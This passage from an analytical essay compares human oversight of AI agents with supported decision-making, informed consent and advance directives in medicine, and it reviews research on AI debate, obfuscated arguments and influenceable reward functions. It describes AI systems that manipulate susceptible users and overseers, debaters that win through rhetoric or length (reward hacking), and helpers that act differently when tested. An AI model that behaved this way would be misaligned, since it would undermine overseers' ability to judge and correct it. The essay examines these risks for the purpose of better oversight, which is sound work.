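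General comments do not bind states. Australia, Canada and Norway have formally declared that they read the Convention as allowing substitutes as a last resort, with safeguards. Donnelly takes a similar position, though she accepts much of the committee's case. Someone with impaired capacity may still have values and a sense of who she is, and needing help to act on them does not make her choices less her own. Donnelly also draws on the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, for whom dignity today means giving everyone the rank once held by nobles. Servants attended closely to a duke's preferences, so on this view ignoring a disabled woman's preferences wrongs her, even if nobody uses force.

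But Donnelly would keep substitute decision-makers alongside supporters, openly call them substitutes, and let them consider more than the person's wishes in a restricted number of situations. That seems right. An unconscious man can't make a decision however much support he has, so somebody else has to make it, and calling that decision an interpretation of his wishes makes it harder to hold the decision-maker to account.

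Few controlled trials have tested whether supported decision-making leads to better decisions. Much of the research describes pilot schemes and how participants felt about them. A better decision is also hard to define when the person has a right to choose unwisely. Medicine has far more evidence on decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or programs that set out a patient's options and help her work out what matters to her. A Cochrane systematic review of 209 studies (Stacey et al., 2024) found that the aids left patients better informed and with a more accurate idea of the risks. Most of these patients could already decide for themselves, so the findings are a reasonable guide to an overseer's situation but a poor one to Hatch's.

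An AI system could also help patients understand what they are consenting to. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, point out that someone buying a house consults websites, relatives and a lawyer, whereas a patient often consents to surgery after one conversation with a doctor. They propose that the patient first discuss her goals with the doctor, then question an AI application at home for as long as she likes. The application reports her questions and any gaps in her understanding to the doctor, who discusses them with her before asking for consent.

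Allen and colleagues worry that such support could become subtle manipulation. They also cite research in which people rated their own understanding of a concept more highly if they believed that experts understood it and could be consulted. An overseer who can ask an AI system to explain everything might likewise feel that she understands an agent's request when she does not.

### How a debate is meant to help

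Researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight. AISI defines it as the problem of correctly rewarding the intended behaviour of AI systems, even when humans cannot efficiently judge that behaviour. One proposed solution is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues introduced in 2018. In a debate, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards that system.

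Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from programming:

1. One AI system writes a large change to a program, too long for a person to review carefully.
2. A second system, rewarded for exposing faults, claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
3. The first system defends its work by tracing what the function does, step by step.
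4. The critic picks out one step, which calls a library of ready-made code, and claims that the library does not behave that way.
5. The first system cites the library's documentation.
6. The critic replies that the live system runs a different version from the one in the documentation.
7. The judge checks which version is running.

The judge settles the dispute without reading the rest of the change. Debate could therefore help an overseer who has too much to check, because the critic picks out the claim she should spend her two minutes on. It could also help against concealment, because the critic gains by revealing whatever the first system left out. If AI systems ever influence people in ways no human can explain, another AI system might still recognise what is happening, but it would have to convince the overseer in terms she can follow.

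All of this depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

### Experiments with human judges

In the first experiments, in 2022, debates of one or two turns about reading passages did not make judges significantly more accurate. Later researchers let the debaters read a story that the judges could not. In a study by Michael and colleagues (2023), human judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between people, compared with 74% after hearing from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters, and their human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for judges who had no help.

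An overseer's position is often different. The engineer can open the same files as the agent but lacks time or expertise. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested a situation closer to hers. They had 507 people judge claims about scientific and technological developments that few non-experts know well. The AI model Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and neither had a hidden text. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Each participant chose between two specific claims, read a debate about them, and chose again. In a comparison condition, participants questioned a single AI adviser assigned to argue for one of the claims, whether it was true or false.

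| Form of help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, each person judging alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

All three improvements after debate were statistically significant, while the small decline with the single adviser was not. Individual judges went from below the 50% expected from guessing to somewhat above it. The advantage over a single adviser is less certain than it looks, because the debate group started ten points lower, which left it more room to improve, and finished only nine points higher.

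Voting worked better than discussion. When Carro and colleagues had groups of judges discuss the question after the debate, accuracy hardly changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%. Confident judges were also right more often. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of all answers after the debate were correct, compared with 74% of answers from judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. An employer could have several overseers judge separately, count their votes, and review the cases where they were unsure.

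Debaters can also win for reasons unrelated to the truth. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, built debates from detective stories in which one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. They rewrote one side's arguments to use a rhetorical trick: an early framing meant to influence how judges read the rest, logical fallacies, professional-sounding jargon, or extra length. The rewritten side was sometimes the one accusing the culprit and sometimes the other. Each of 369 people judged one debate, with a bonus for naming the culprit.

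Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side using the trick (about 3 to 14 points, allowing for the margin of error). No single trick had a significant effect by itself, so it is unclear which ones worked. Liu and colleagues also selected for effective material, keeping only debates in which the trick swayed at least one of six AI models and pushed none the other way. They did not compare debate with having no debate, so their result is compatible with Carro and colleagues' finding that debate helps. Only one debater in each story used tricks. If both did, the effects might cancel out, or the judge might decide on rhetoric alone.

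Training would probably teach debaters such tricks, since it rewards whatever wins. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker AI judge accepted its answers (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). With no opponent, the model learned to get the judge to accept wrong answers. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%.

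In early runs, though, the critic wrote longer and longer objections until it won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting objections to 150 words, which also left the critic less room to explain real faults. Their judge was an AI model, and people may not have the same weakness. But people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were also easier to persuade when the AI could write at length, so it would be sensible to limit length for human judges too.

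### Arguments that nobody can refute

Debate works only if the honest side can point to the flaw in the dishonest side's argument. In experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020, dishonest debaters prevented this by breaking an easy question into many difficult claims. At least one of the claims must be false, but neither side can find out which. This is now known as the obfuscated-arguments problem.

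Suppose an agent defends its database change with a hundred claims about how parts of the system interact. The critic is sure the change will fail, because it has seen similar changes fail, but finding the false claim would take more computation than either the agent or the critic has. When the judge asks which claim is wrong, the critic can't say, so the agent wins. The judge can't reject all such arguments, because a sound argument with a hundred difficult steps looks the same to her. Extra time would help an engineer check forty ordinary claims, but it would not help here.

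One 2024 reply was to make debaters write out the whole argument in a form people can check. A dishonest debater then cannot hide the flaw, but the judge loses the main benefit of debate, which is being able to look at just one small part of the argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead shift the burden of locating the error, in effect, from the critic to the system whose work is under review. That system, the prover, still breaks its answer into claims. The critic, now called the estimator, assigns each claim a probability instead of having to find the false one. The prover must then pick one of those probabilities and argue that it is wrong in a particular direction, for example too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If the hundred claims look suspect, the estimator can give many of them low probabilities. A prover that can't locate the flaw can't reliably identify which of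 these estimates is unreasonable, so it tends to lose.

They prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with little more computation than its opponent. An honest prover can also win if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its claims do not overturn the conclusion. Long chains of reasoning easily fail this test. If a conclusion needs a hundred independent claims to be true, it is about 90% likely when each claim is 99.9% likely, but only about 37% likely when each is 99% likely. Few people, and perhaps few AI systems, could tell 99% from 99.9%.

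The method therefore rejects true answers for which nobody can find a stable argument. That is usually the right way to err for an engineer deciding about a live database. Three of the co-authors found and corrected a mistake in how the first version of the proof defined stability, and the revised paper appeared in July 2026.

When the worry is influence on the judge, the theorem's more important limit is its assumption that human judges answer small questions correctly. Liu and colleagues' judges could be swayed by rhetoric even in a short detective story. A debater that can sway the judge on the final small question doesn't need to obfuscate.

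### Judging without an answer key

With mathematics problems and detective stories, researchers know the right answer, so they can tell whether an AI helper is leading people towards it. Many overseers have no known answer to check against. Someone deciding which safety research to pursue, or whether a model's risk assessment is adequate, may not find out for years whether she was right.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models make one such judgment. Experienced safety researchers scored AI-written research proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the scores differed by at least two points and the researchers were highly confident. They estimate that another human expert would agree with the researchers about which proposal was better 77% of the time. The best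 model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Most of the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

The labels record what experts preferred, and experts can be wrong. Estimated agreement among the researchers was only 53% before discussion and filtering. It was 68% for the strongly held preferences that remained afterward, but discussion can also lead people to agree on the same mistake. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, where answers could be checked, discussion did not improve accuracy.

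Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, avoided the problem by creating the flaws themselves. They took experiment designs from published papers, made a second version of each with one methodological flaw, and asked models which was sounder. Opus 5 was right 77.9% of the time. The models' answers depended heavily on which version came first, and they favoured flawed designs that looked more specific, transparent or conventional. An AI adviser can apparently be swayed by presentation much as a human judge can, so it may fail to warn the judge when presentation is misleading her.

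AI models do much better when they can try things out. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed machine-learning experiments, saw the results and designed the next ones, while another AI system did the coding. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human expert on each task. A committee deciding on a release gets little such feedback before it votes, so its position is closer to that in TASTE, where AI advice currently adds little.

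### Whoever helps can also steer

A brother who explains a tenancy agreement to his sister can influence her decision by choosing which clauses to mention. To guard against such influence, Article 12 of the Convention requires safeguards that keep support free of conflicts of interest and undue influence, fit it to the person's circumstances, and ensure that it respects their will and preferences. The measures must last no longer than necessary, and an independent body must review them regularly. The General Comment adds that the person may refuse or end support, and it lists fear, aggression, threats, deception and manipulation as signs of undue influence.

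A social worker could notice some of those signs in the brother but would have more trouble with an AI helper. An AI system can persuade people without frightening them, by making more claims than they can check. A reviewer who searched transcripts for threats and lies would catch some concealment but miss this kind of influence. An effect that no human can explain might leave no recognisable sign.

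Debate breaks the rule against conflicts of interest by design, because each debater gains by winning. Courts do something similar with opposing barristers, and it can work well if the two sides are really opposed. In both Carro and colleagues' and Kenton and colleagues' experiments, however, the same model played both sides. Two copies of one model could argue about whether a database change is safe and both fail to address why the agent needs access. Using models from different companies would reduce that risk, though models trained on similar text may still overlook some of the same problems.

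The requirement that support be temporary is hard to meet at work, where people tend to keep using tools that help them. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) reports that auditors who had mostly worked with decision-support systems were worse at audit tasks than equally experienced colleagues. It also describes students who wrote good comments on each other's work with an AI tool, but shorter, vaguer ones once they no longer had it. An overseer who relies on AI critics could similarly become less able to judge when the critics are wrong.

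Allen and colleagues are more optimistic. They compare skilled use of technology to memory, which people trust by default while noticing when something seems off. But people usually develop that sense by finding out when they were wrong. Buijsman and colleagues point out that a radiologist can see when a patient's breathing has spoiled a scan, whereas AI systems seldom give such a warning. Their argument seems stronger for overseers, because many never learn which of their approvals were mistakes. Buijsman and colleagues recommend training that protects people's skills, information about when a system is likely to fail, and deliberate friction before a choice.

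Independent review carries over best, because a reviewer can measure the effect of support without understanding how it works. An employer could mix cases with known answers into overseers' work, have the AI helper argue for the right answer in half and the wrong answer in the other half, and see whether the overseers' answers match the truth or the helper's argument. If the overseers wrote down their own view before getting help, as Carro and colleagues' participants did, the employer could also see what the help had changed. Such tests can't cover questions nobody knows how to answer, and they would give misleading results if the helper could recognise them and behave differently.

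The Convention's main standard, the person's own will and preferences, fits overseers least well. Hatch's supporters succeed if she lives as she wants to, and the General Comment defends her right to take risks and make mistakes. But the engineer's mistakes harm the people whose records are in the database. Her employer may therefore require her to use a critic she finds tiresome, or take away an AI adviser she likes. She should still keep, in full, Hatch's right to hear all the support on offer and say no.

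## Consent and instructions given in advance

Support cannot protect an overseer from an influence that her supporters do not notice either. She could try to guard against it in advance, while her judgment is still her own. Patients also make decisions in advance, when they consent to a procedure they will not be able to follow, such as an operation under anaesthetic, and when they leave instructions for a time when they can no longer decide. In both cases the earlier decision overrides the person's later view, which is a problem if the person has learned something in between.

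### What a person has to understand

In *Informed Consent*, Millum and Bromwich (2021) describe what they call the standard view, that a research participant's consent is valid only if she understands everything the researcher is required to tell her. Much medical research would fail that test. In a survey they cite of American cancer patients in clinical trials, 29% wrongly agreed that the trial treatment had already been proved the best for their type of cancer, another 40% were unsure, and 64% did not recognise that taking part carried risks beyond those of standard treatment.

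Sreenivasan (2007), in *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, replies that the standard view confuses an ideal with a minimum. Researchers should try to help people understand, but someone who does not understand what they tell her can still validly consent. As Bromwich (2014) reconstructs the argument in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, it covers trials that an ethics committee has approved, that are past the earliest phase of testing, and that are worth joining for the participant's own sake. Participants are supposed to understand the risks so that they can protect their interests, and in such a trial those interests are already safe. Bromwich objects that hardly any trials qualify, because researchers take extra blood samples, scans and biopsies to answer their scientific question, and these add risk without helping the patient. Sreenivasan's argument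 would apply even less well to an overseer, since nobody has checked that the influence on her is good for anyone.

Millum and Bromwich also reject the standard view, but without assuming that the trial is good for the participant. A researcher might know of two risks of a drug, disclose both, and warn that there may be others. If she also knows of a third risk and hides it, the participant's consent is invalid, even though he understands exactly as much as if she knew of only two. They conclude that the main purpose of disclosure is to stop one person from controlling another's decision by controlling what he hears. The participant needs to understand only that he is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he is permitting, not the risks.

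That can look too weak. In one of Millum and Bromwich's invented cases, a patient named Billy stares out of the window while a doctor explains an experimental brain implant for his epilepsy. He understands that surgeons will open his skull, but little else. Millum and Bromwich agree that enrolling him seems wrong. But if the doctor explained everything clearly, they attribute the wrong to a breach of a separate duty to help people decide well, which becomes stricter as the stakes rise.

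Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, thinks consent itself requires more. In his example, a medic finds a refugee trapped in a damaged shelter. Moving the refugee now carries a 50% risk of paralysis. Engineers could do it safely later, but there is a 10% chance that the shelter collapses first. The two share no language, so the medic mimes the move and the refugee gives a thumbs-up. The medic has hidden nothing and explained all he can, but Dougherty denies that this is valid consent, because the refugee doesn't know about the risk of paralysis or the alternatives. He does think people can consent to risks whose nature they can't grasp, provided they know roughly how likely and how bad the risks are.

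Dougherty's view seems better where a lot is at stake, and even he doesn't require a patient to understand how a treatment works. An overseer's consent is therefore not invalid merely because she can't explain how an AI system's words affect her. But the means matter more with influence than with surgery. A patient has no particular reason to care which receptors an anaesthetic acts on, whereas it matters a great deal whether an AI system changed an overseer's mind with evidence or by wearing her down. So she needs to know at least what kinds of means she is permitting.

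People who agree to something unknown usually have a rough range of acts in mind, and their consent covers only that range. In Dougherty's discussion of surprises, Taylor asks to surprise Cameron by doing something unannounced, and Cameron agrees. If Taylor then throws a punch, Cameron can fairly complain that this was not what they had in mind.

Consent given in advance may cover less than it seems to. O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, points out that people consent to an action under some description, and that this consent does not extend to its consequences or finer details. A patient can agree to a genetic test without agreeing to hear the bad news it might bring. Likewise, an engineer who agrees to work with an AI agent has agreed to read its messages, but not to end the year valuing caution less. Her employer could list that possibility in her contract along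 with fifty others, but O'Neill argues that consent obtained by overwhelming people justifies nothing.

### Agreeing to what one cannot follow

In a blinded trial, participants agree not to know which of two treatments they are getting, but they know what both treatments are and what the researchers hope to find out. A doctor can look up a participant's treatment in an emergency, a monitoring committee can recommend stopping the trial, and any participant may leave.

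Some studies go further and need participants to believe something false. To separate a drug's chemical effect from the effect of expecting it, researchers may give people the drug while telling them it is a placebo, or the reverse. Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, defend "authorised deception", in which researchers tell people before they decide whether to take part that some of the information they receive will or may be misleading. *Honesty in Human Subject Research* adds that researchers can name the area in which they may deceive people, such as how effective the pills are, and promise to be honest about the rest.

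*Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* raises several problems. Participants may try to guess what the lie is, which could distort the results, and knowing that they will be lied to could make them anxious. Researchers also can't be sure what a particular person would object to without discussing the details with her. The guessing may be a smaller problem than it seems, because when Martin and Katz (2010) tested authorised deception in a pain experiment, warning the volunteers did not reduce the placebo effect.

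Authorised deception could be useful in AI oversight. Airport security agencies insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, with the screeners' knowledge. An AI company could similarly tell its overseers that some of the requests they see will be fakes with a hidden fault, without saying which. The overseers would know what sort of deception to expect and why, and they would learn afterwards which requests were fake.

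When a medical AI is opaque, even the doctor can't explain its reasoning to the patient. The philosopher Sam Director distinguishes two kinds of consent, as the University of Richmond's *Can AI Be Your Doctor — and Should It Be?* (2025) reports. In first-order consent, the patient can learn how her doctor reached a diagnosis. In higher-order consent, she may not know how an AI system reached it, but she knows how reliable the system is. Director argues that higher-order consent is morally worthwhile and compatible with the use of black-box medical AI. Insisting on explanations may not be an option anyway, since Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2026) note in *When is it safe to introduce an AI system into healthcare?* that interpretable alternatives may be impossible for large language models.

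Higher-order consent depends on a track record that doesn't come from the system itself. Pathologists can check an AI diagnosis against a biopsy. But if a company measures an agent's reliability by how often engineers approve its work, an agent that influences the engineers also improves its own record.

In all of these agreements, the person permits a **bounded class of acts**, for a **purpose she knows**, by **someone accountable for them**, and she has a **way out**. Not every valid agreement needs all four features. Millum and Bromwich observe that where people don't normally state their purpose, consent can be valid without knowing it, as when someone lends a car for an hour without knowing why the borrower needs it. But the purpose matters more when the permission is vague, because it is then one of the few limits on what the other party may do.

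| Agreement | Acts permitted | Purpose | Who answers for it | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General anaesthetic | Drugs that keep her unconscious for one operation | Painless surgery | The anaesthetist | Refusing beforehand |
| Blinded trial | One of two named treatments | Comparing them | The researchers | Leaving at any time |
| Authorised deception | False information about named parts of a study | Research, with details to follow | The researchers | Leaving at any time |
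| Opaque diagnostic AI | One diagnosis or treatment plan | Her health | Her doctor | A second opinion, or refusal |
| An agent's influence on an engineer | Anything it writes while they work together | Finishing the task, as far as anyone knows | Her employer and the developer | Ending the conversation, if she still wants to |

An employer could improve most of the last row by limiting what the agent may discuss and for how long, and by naming a manager who answers for the effects. O'Neill's remedy for complexity is similar. She wants trustworthy institutions that give people simple ways to check that what they agreed to is what happens, and to hold those in charge accountable.

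The option to leave a conversation is harder to protect. Dougherty describes a physician who gives a patient a sedative for anxiety, which also makes the patient less concerned about risk, and then gets his agreement to an operation. That agreement is invalid because the physician relied on judgment he had impaired. An agent that lowered an engineer's guard over a long conversation and then asked for her approval would be in much the same position. She could still leave, but the conversation may have removed her reasons for doing so. To protect herself against that, she would have to decide beforehand when to stop.

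### Instructions that bind a later self

People mostly use advance directives to refuse treatment. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, doctors in England and Wales must respect a valid advance refusal, but a patient can't use an advance directive to demand a treatment. Her refusal lapses if she withdraws it while she has capacity, or if she has since done something clearly inconsistent with it. It also doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that she did not anticipate the current circumstances and that they would have affected her decision.

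Planning ahead can work well when someone helps with it. In an Australian trial, Detering and colleagues (2010) offered some hospital patients aged 80 or over a facilitated discussion of their wishes. Among patients who died within six months, staff had known and followed the wishes of 25 of the 29 who were offered the discussion, compared with 8 of the 27 who received ordinary care. Fagerlin and Schneider (2004), in *Enough*, are much more sceptical about written forms, arguing that people often don't know what they will want, struggle to put it into usable instructions, and change their minds.

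Advance directives normally take effect once a patient has lost capacity, but a Ulysses contract is meant to bind even someone who can still argue against it. In the myth, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any order to release him. He also blocks their ears with wax, which matters as much as the rope because a crew that could hear the song would have untied him and steered for the rocks.

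Some people with bipolar disorder want an arrangement like this, in which a patient who is well asks her doctors to admit her to hospital at the first signs of mania, even if she then refuses. Gergel and colleagues (2021) analysed comments on the idea from 565 people with the disorder in the UK, and 82% were in favour. Many said that their thinking became distorted in a recognisable way when they were ill. The respondents had chosen to comment, so support among everyone with the disorder may differ. Their reason is still a good one, because they have been through earlier episodes and know what they are guarding against. Once they recover, they can also say whether their doctors did the right thing.

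An overseer lacks both advantages. Nobody can yet tell her what harmful AI influence feels like, and a gradual change in her values might never reverse. But a Ulysses contract burdens her much less than it does a patient. Enforcing one can mean locking a patient up, while for an engineer it means delaying a database change.

### Which self should decide

In 1991 Andrew Firlik, a medical student, described a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom he called Margo. She read mysteries without keeping her place, painted the same picture over and over, and struck him as one of the happiest people he had ever known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo had signed a directive years earlier refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she developed once she had dementia. He asked what doctors should do if she now had such an illness and they could easily cure it.

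Dworkin thought that respecting Margo's autonomy required following the directive. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life go well by the person's own standards. On his view, autonomy protects people's ability to shape their lives around their critical interests. Margo has lost that ability, so the decisions she made before losing it still have authority. He allowed that people might have other reasons for treating her, but thought that treating her would override her autonomy.

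Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that healthy people are poor judges of life with dementia. Someone who signs a directive at 50 has little idea of what she will enjoy at 75, and by then she can't revise it. Dresser also doubted Dworkin's apparent assumption that most people plan their lives as a coherent story. She argued that Margo is a person with interests now, and that letting her die of a curable illness would sacrifice them to the opinions of someone who had never been in her position.

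**Agnieszka Jaworska**, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), accepted that autonomy matters but thought Dworkin's standard for it was too demanding. To value something, in her sense, a person must think it worth wanting and regard losing interest in it as a mistake, but doesn't need to remember her whole life or see how it fits together. Jaworska therefore counts many people with mid-stage Alzheimer's as still able to value things. If Margo merely enjoys her sandwiches, Dworkin may be right about her, but if she still values something, her present view has authority too.

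This dispute has reached the Dutch courts. In 2016 a doctor ended the life of a woman with advanced dementia who had asked for euthanasia in writing while she was still capable of deciding. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee, and when the woman sat up during the procedure, her family held her down. A court acquitted the doctor in 2019, and the Dutch Supreme Court ruled the following year that doctors may act on such earlier requests.

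The main premise of Dworkin's argument doesn't hold for an overseer. The engineer who has changed her mind still has all her faculties, so her earlier self can't claim authority as the only one able to think about what matters. The later engineer easily meets Jaworska's standard. Dresser's argument also favours her, since she has read the agent's case and her earlier self had not.

But none of the three philosophers was writing about a change that somebody else might have wanted. Alzheimer's disease gains nothing from Margo's contentment, whereas an agent whose developers rewarded it for getting approvals does better when the engineer becomes relaxed about granting them. That is a reason to distrust her later self, whatever her abilities. The philosophers were also asking who has authority over Margo's own life. The engineer's rule protects other people's records, so her employer may decide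 which of her selves to follow without wronging either.

### Before and after the conversation

Suppose she sets herself a rule one morning that no agent may change the live database until someone has shown that a backup works. After lunch an agent asks to go ahead without the test. Before the conversation, she values approving the change at 2 out of 10 and refusing it at 6. An hour later she values approval at 9 and refusal at 3, and she wants to drop the rule.

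| | Approve | Refuse | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 2 | 6 | Refuse |
| After the conversation | 9 | 3 | Approve |

In the morning, the overseer would have been alarmed to hear what she would approve that afternoon. By the afternoon, she thinks the rule she set that morning was timid. If her manager then asks whether she is glad she changed her mind, she is bound to say yes, because she is judging the change by her new views.

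Combining the scores doesn't settle it either. Approval gets 11 points and refusal gets 9. Approval leaves the earlier self 4 points below her preferred choice, and refusal leaves the later self 6 points below hers. Both calculations favour approval, but only because the later self feels more strongly, and the agent produced that strength of feeling. If the agent had been less persuasive and the later self had scored approval at 6 and refusal at 5, refusal would have won by 11 points to 8. Any method that counts strength of feeling will reward an agent for producing more of it.

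The four scores could also be the same whether or not she had learned anything from the agent. It might show her that the database holds only copies, which another system rebuilds every night. Or it might exaggerate the harm a delay would do, flatter her experience, and not mention that some of the records exist nowhere else.

### AI that can change how people judge it

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, state this problem mathematically. Researchers often model an AI system's task as a Markov decision process, in which the system takes an action *a* in state *s* and moves to a new state *s′*, and a fixed reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) scores each step. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function depend on the person's cognitive state θ, meaning anything that affects her evaluations, including beliefs, preferences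 and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as *s*. Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous if no way of behaving is best according to every θ the person could end up with. The engineer's afternoon is a simple example.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whom a recommender system could turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob currently rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Once converted, he would rate the same material at +100 and want more. A system that adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step loses 100 at the first step, regains it at the second and is ahead from the third, so it converts him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics fits a different story in which the influence seems welcome. The mathematics alone may therefore not show whether to trust Bob's ratings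 from before or after the change.

They compare eight objectives a developer might give such a system. The table applies each one to the engineer's case, assuming the agent either persuades her and gets approval or leaves her alone and gets a refusal.

| Objective | Whose values count | What the agent would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at each moment | Persuade her (9 beats 6) | Rewards changing her |
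| Final reward | Hers at the end | Persuade her (9 beats 6) | Ignores what she wanted earlier |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start | Leave her alone (6 beats 2) | Can lock in her first opinion |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the agent | Leave her alone, if she would not have changed anyway | Rules out improving on her natural development |
| Constrained real-time | Hers at each moment, but the agent may not alter them | Leave her alone | Prevents useful teaching too |
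| Myopic | Hers now, for the next step only | Nothing to gain from persuasion that pays off later | Quick tricks still pay |
| Privileged | One set that somebody has picked as correct | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | Leave her alone | May permit nothing but inaction |

A system that counts only a person's initial values can still have an incentive to influence that person. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he is miserable.

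ParetoUD is their own proposal. A policy, meaning a way for the system to behave, is "unambiguously desirable" if it scores at least as well as inaction by the lights of every θ the person could reach:

EU(policy, θ) ≥ EU(inaction, θ) for every θ

EU stands for expected total reward. Among the policies that pass the test, the system picks one that no other passing policy can beat for one θ without doing worse for another. Persuading the engineer fails the test because her earlier self scores the result at 2 and inaction at 6. It also fails on the afternoon when the agent is telling her the truth. Of the eight objectives, only the privileged one could treat the two afternoons differently, and only if someone had already worked out which of her selves was right.

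Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on engagement already resemble the real-time objective. They compare the usual training of chatbots on human ratings to the final-reward objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. They also show that changing how far ahead a system plans is not a reliable fix. Systems that plan only a short way ahead can't carry out long-term strategies, but they may choose clickbait, which attracts clicks immediately and reduces trust later.

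Their model assumes that everyone knows the person's possible reward functions and what would have happened without the system. The second assumption is a problem for overseers. An engineer who works with agents all day has no uninfluenced opinion of their requests to use as a baseline, and an agent also influences her when it stays silent about a risk.

Experiments have since borne out part of the worry. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) describes language models trained to get good ratings from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate or deceive susceptible users, even when these were only 2% of the total, and behaved normally with the rest, so average scores could easily hide the manipulation. Adding safety training or filtering the data with another model helped in some settings but led to subtler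 manipulation in others.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that requiring a system to do no worse than inaction by every standard makes alignment trivial, unless developers add some view about which changes in people are acceptable. It treats influence on preferences as unavoidable and not bad in itself. That seems right, so the engineer's manager still needs some way to tell the two afternoons apart.

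### Learning or corruption

The manager could begin by separating the effect of the facts from the effect of the rest of the conversation. A third person checks the facts the agent relied on and looks for others that point the other way. A colleague who agreed with the morning's rule, and who has not read the agent's messages, then gets a short list of the facts. If he also moves from 2 to about 9, the facts were enough. If he stays at 2, something else in the conversation moved the engineer to 9. That could have been a good explanation that the list left out, so the manager would need to look further before judging what happened.

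Another way is to ask whether the agent would have changed her mind even if the request had been dangerous. The employer can test the agent as it would test an AI helper, by letting it argue for planted requests, half safe and half dangerous. Suppose engineers approve 30% of both kinds before hearing the agent. If they then approve 80% of the safe requests and 20% of the dangerous ones, the agent is helping them tell the two apart. If they approve 80% of both, it is only making them more likely to approve. The test measures the agent's general effect, though, and can't show what happened to this engineer that afternoon.

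Her own confidence is weak evidence, since she would be confident on either afternoon. The persistence of a new opinion is also weak evidence, since a false belief can last for years if nothing contradicts it.

The engineer can provide the best evidence only beforehand, by writing down, along with the rule, what would justify an exception, such as proof that another system holds every record. If the agent then supplies that proof and a colleague confirms it, her change of mind no longer conflicts with her earlier decision, because she approved it in advance. If the agent persuades her on grounds she never listed, the rule stays in force until someone outside the conversation has reviewed them. English law makes a similar exception for circumstances that a patient did not anticipate, but other people judge whether it applies because the patient no longer can. The engineer could still judge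 this herself, but she should not do so alone.

As in Ulysses' arrangement, the engineer should not be able to release herself from such a rule by insisting, and only someone who has not read the agent's argument should be able to lift it. The rule should bind in one direction only, as advance refusals do in English law. She can commit herself that morning to refusing, and she can still refuse requests the rule allows, but a promise to approve whatever the agent asks for would take away the judgment she is there to exercise.

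The rule will sometimes block a safe change because nobody foresaw that morning why it would be safe. For a routine database change, that means losing a day. During an outage, when every hour without the change does harm, it could be the wrong rule.

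## Surrogates and substituted judgment

Many patients leave no instructions, and those who do eventually face a situation their instructions don't cover. Somebody else then has to decide for them. An engineer might also need a stand-in when a rule set in the morning doesn't cover a request that comes in the afternoon, although the person best placed to decide for a patient may not be the right kind of person to decide for an overseer.

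### Deciding as the patient would have decided

Suppose a man is in a coma with failing kidneys, and nobody knows whether he would have wanted dialysis. Substituted judgment requires his surrogate to decide as he would have, even if she dreads dialysis herself or thinks it would do him good.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* distinguishes two elements of this standard, the counterfactual question of what the patient would have decided and the normative claim that this decision is the right one. The usual defence of the claim is respect for the patient's former autonomy. The man can't run his life now, but he did for decades, and a surrogate who follows his values treats them as still counting.

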